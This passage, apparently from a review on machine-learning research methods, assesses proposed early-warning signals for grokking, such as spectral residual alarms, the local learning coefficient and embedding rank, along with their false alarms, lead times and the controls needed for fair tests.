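In the same experiments, Xu tested whether the weights' path through training could give a warning. Xu measured how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. In one run on Dyck, this share peaked at step 600 and then began to fall, 2,300 steps before grokking. On SCAN, it kept rising through grokking and beyond, so a developer watching for a fall would have had no warning.

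The timing of a related measurement, the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix, also varied by task. The gap opened before grokking on modular arithmetic but after it on SCAN and Dyck. Spectral concentration is therefore not a universal precursor, even among small transformers that grok.

### Detection with known false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, treat this as a detection problem and report both false alarms and lead times. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and followed 100 fixed training examples. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability of each example's correct answer and summarised the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

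They then divided training into windows of 500 steps and, for each window, fitted a linear rule that predicts the next set of quantiles from recent ones. The residual is the size of the rule's errors relative to the size of the data. A linear rule exactly reproduces a quantity that shrinks by 1% at every step, so the residual is zero. If the quantity suddenly changes direction, the rule fits badly and the residual rises.

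The main alarm sounds when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues set this rule by judgement instead of tuning it on the test runs. They tested it on new seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and compared it with two simpler rules.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected in time | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
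| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The main rule gave more false alarms than timely warnings. Its median lead was about a third of the usual 3,400 steps to grokking, but this comes from only four leads, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a second group of seeds, the rule gave almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

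The main result is an AUROC of 0.93, which is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. With 5 and 12 runs in the two groups, there are 60 such pairs, so 0.93 corresponds to 56 pairs in the right order. The AUROC measures how well the residual separates the two groups, not how early it does so.

#### What the residual may be detecting

Wang and colleagues trained their models with five levels of weight decay and excluded the highest because those runs generalised too early to count as grokking. Four new seeds at each of the three lowest levels would make 12 runs, the same number that failed. If those were the runs that failed, the weight decay setting alone would have perfectly separated them from the rest before training began.

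The total size of the weights, which depends strongly on weight decay, also separated runs, with an AUROC of 0.98 in a comparison on 22 runs. In the same comparison, the highest residual in each run scored only 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The two residual scores don't contradict each other, because they come from different procedures, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the scoring procedure.

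Weight size was less useful for predicting when a run would grok. Wang and colleagues set both alarms to a 50% false-alarm rate on one group of seeds and tested them on another. The residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, while the weight-size alarm never went off. Weight size may therefore indicate whether a run will grok, while the residual gives some indication of when.

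Some of the false alarms may also have been correct warnings that came early. Training stopped at 6,000 steps, and some runs without weight decay have taken more than 500,000 steps to generalise.

#### Choice of measurement

Wang and colleagues compared four measurements on only four grokking runs, and the log-probability of the correct answer worked best. It triggered an alarm in all four runs, but only two of the alarms came before grokking, by 142 and 1,062 steps. The other three measurements were the network's raw output scores, one based on the highest-scoring answers, and one based on internal activity. None of them triggered an alarm before grokking. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to their method, which is suited to measurements that give a single number per example.

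They also tested whether the alarm was useful for controlling training by halving the learning rate when it sounded. This produced no reliable speed-up, and one of the ten runs failed to grok, whereas none failed when they halved the rate at a fixed or random step.

The residual does seem to mark periods when the network is easily disturbed. The same random change to the weights altered accuracy about three times as much when the residual was high as when it was low. This makes the residual useful for choosing which checkpoints to study closely, even if it is a poor warning signal.

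### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, provides a different measure of the loss surface, the local learning coefficient λ. It describes how quickly the set of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the permitted increase in loss gets smaller. If the permitted increase is ε, the volume of this set is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

For a network with one weight and a loss of *w*², λ is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, which is much flatter near zero, λ is ¼. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the set by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. A low coefficient means many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the network counts as simpler in this theory.

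Researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly moving the weights around their current values and measuring how much the average loss rises. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of small transformers and divided training into stages at the points where it levelled off. In a two-layer language model, the stages matched changes in what the model had learned. It first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads.

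The coefficient changes during these stages, along with the model's behaviour, which is better evidence that it tracks transitions than that it precedes them. An observer also needs later measurements to confirm that a curve has levelled off. The order of the stages could still give warning, since previous-token heads form before the full induction circuit, but Howe's alarm uses that order by measuring the heads directly. In addition, the theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached.

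### Measurements that are still changing

Researchers often compare networks at the moment of grokking, for example to test whether stronger regularisation gives simpler solutions. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong checked whether such comparisons are reliable by training networks for up to 200,000 steps. For each network, Truong recorded when test accuracy reached 90% and when the effective rank of the embeddings had completed 90% of its fall from its value at that time to its final value.

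In one experiment, Truong held the total size of the weights at different multiples of its value when a normal run groks. At grokking, the effective rank was about 46 at a multiple of 1.00 and about 48 at 1.05, so the two networks looked similarly complex. After long training, the first network's effective rank was still about 42, while the second's had fallen to about 12. Comparing the networks only at grokking would have missed this difference.

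The problem affects other measures and tasks too. When MLPs trained on addition with ordinary weight decay grokked, two other measures of rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank, were also about 1.4 to 2.2 times their final values. On a parity task, effective rank fell from 23 to 3. In a one-layer transformer, the embeddings' rank was typically about 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value, a smaller error than in the MLPs.

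#### The effect of normalisation

The timing also depends on LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales a network's internal activity. In a transformer without it, 87% of the total fall in rank had happened by the time the network grokked. When Truong added LayerNorm and changed nothing else, only 25% of the fall had happened by then. The experiment used few seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a warning threshold chosen for one transformer might not work for another, because most of the fall could come after grokking.

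Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. Before testing this, Truong decided that the result would support the idea only if less than 40% of the compression happened before grokking. The test added only a rescaling of the embeddings, and 90% of the compression happened before grokking, so Truong rejected the explanation.

#### When the final value is not final

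Training for longer doesn't always solve the problem. In some MLPs with low weight decay, effective rank stayed near 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later. Someone who stopped during the plateau would have mistaken 22 for the final value. The audit therefore checks that the final level has stopped changing. It also excludes networks that never fully generalise.

The audit also corrected one of Truong's own results. With five weight sizes on the addition task, the time of compression appeared to rise with weight size, with a rank correlation of 0.95. With nine sizes, the correlation fell to 0.29. The audit shows that measuring at grokking is unsafe, but it does not show how often the practice has misled researchers, and Truong does not claim that it led any particular published study to a false conclusion.

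### What a fair test needs

A fair test requires runs that never grok but otherwise resemble those that do. Many of the comparisons above use networks with less weight decay as the failed runs, so a signal could pass by responding only to weight decay. Xu's two failed operations are better controls because they used the same training settings as the successful ones. The defect rose in the failed operations too. Researchers could also create controls by withholding so much training data that a network can't generalise.

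The number of failed runs matters as much as their type. With no false alarms in 12 failed runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be above 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5% would take 59 failed runs without a false alarm. This is feasible for small transformers, and Xu estimates that all the SCAN and Dyck experiments take about 24 hours in total on one Apple computer.

Researchers should fix the alarm rule and the definition of the transition before the test runs begin. The definition matters because changing it from 98% to 95% accuracy removed most of the defect's lead on Dyck. Researchers should also report late alarms. The median lead for Wang and colleagues' main rule was 1,068 steps among timely alarms but 574 among all alarms in grokking runs.

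The rule must then work on tasks that were not used to design it. Xu's transfer from arithmetic to SCAN and Dyck meets this condition for detecting grokking, but not for avoiding false alarms. Wang and colleagues' rule also gave warnings on modular multiplication, but with less lead time, and it failed in some versions of addition, including one trained on half of the table.

Finally, the simple baselines should include the training settings, the size of the weights, elapsed training time, and an alarm triggered when test accuracy reaches 10%. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed rules out both training time and settings as explanations for a signal's success.
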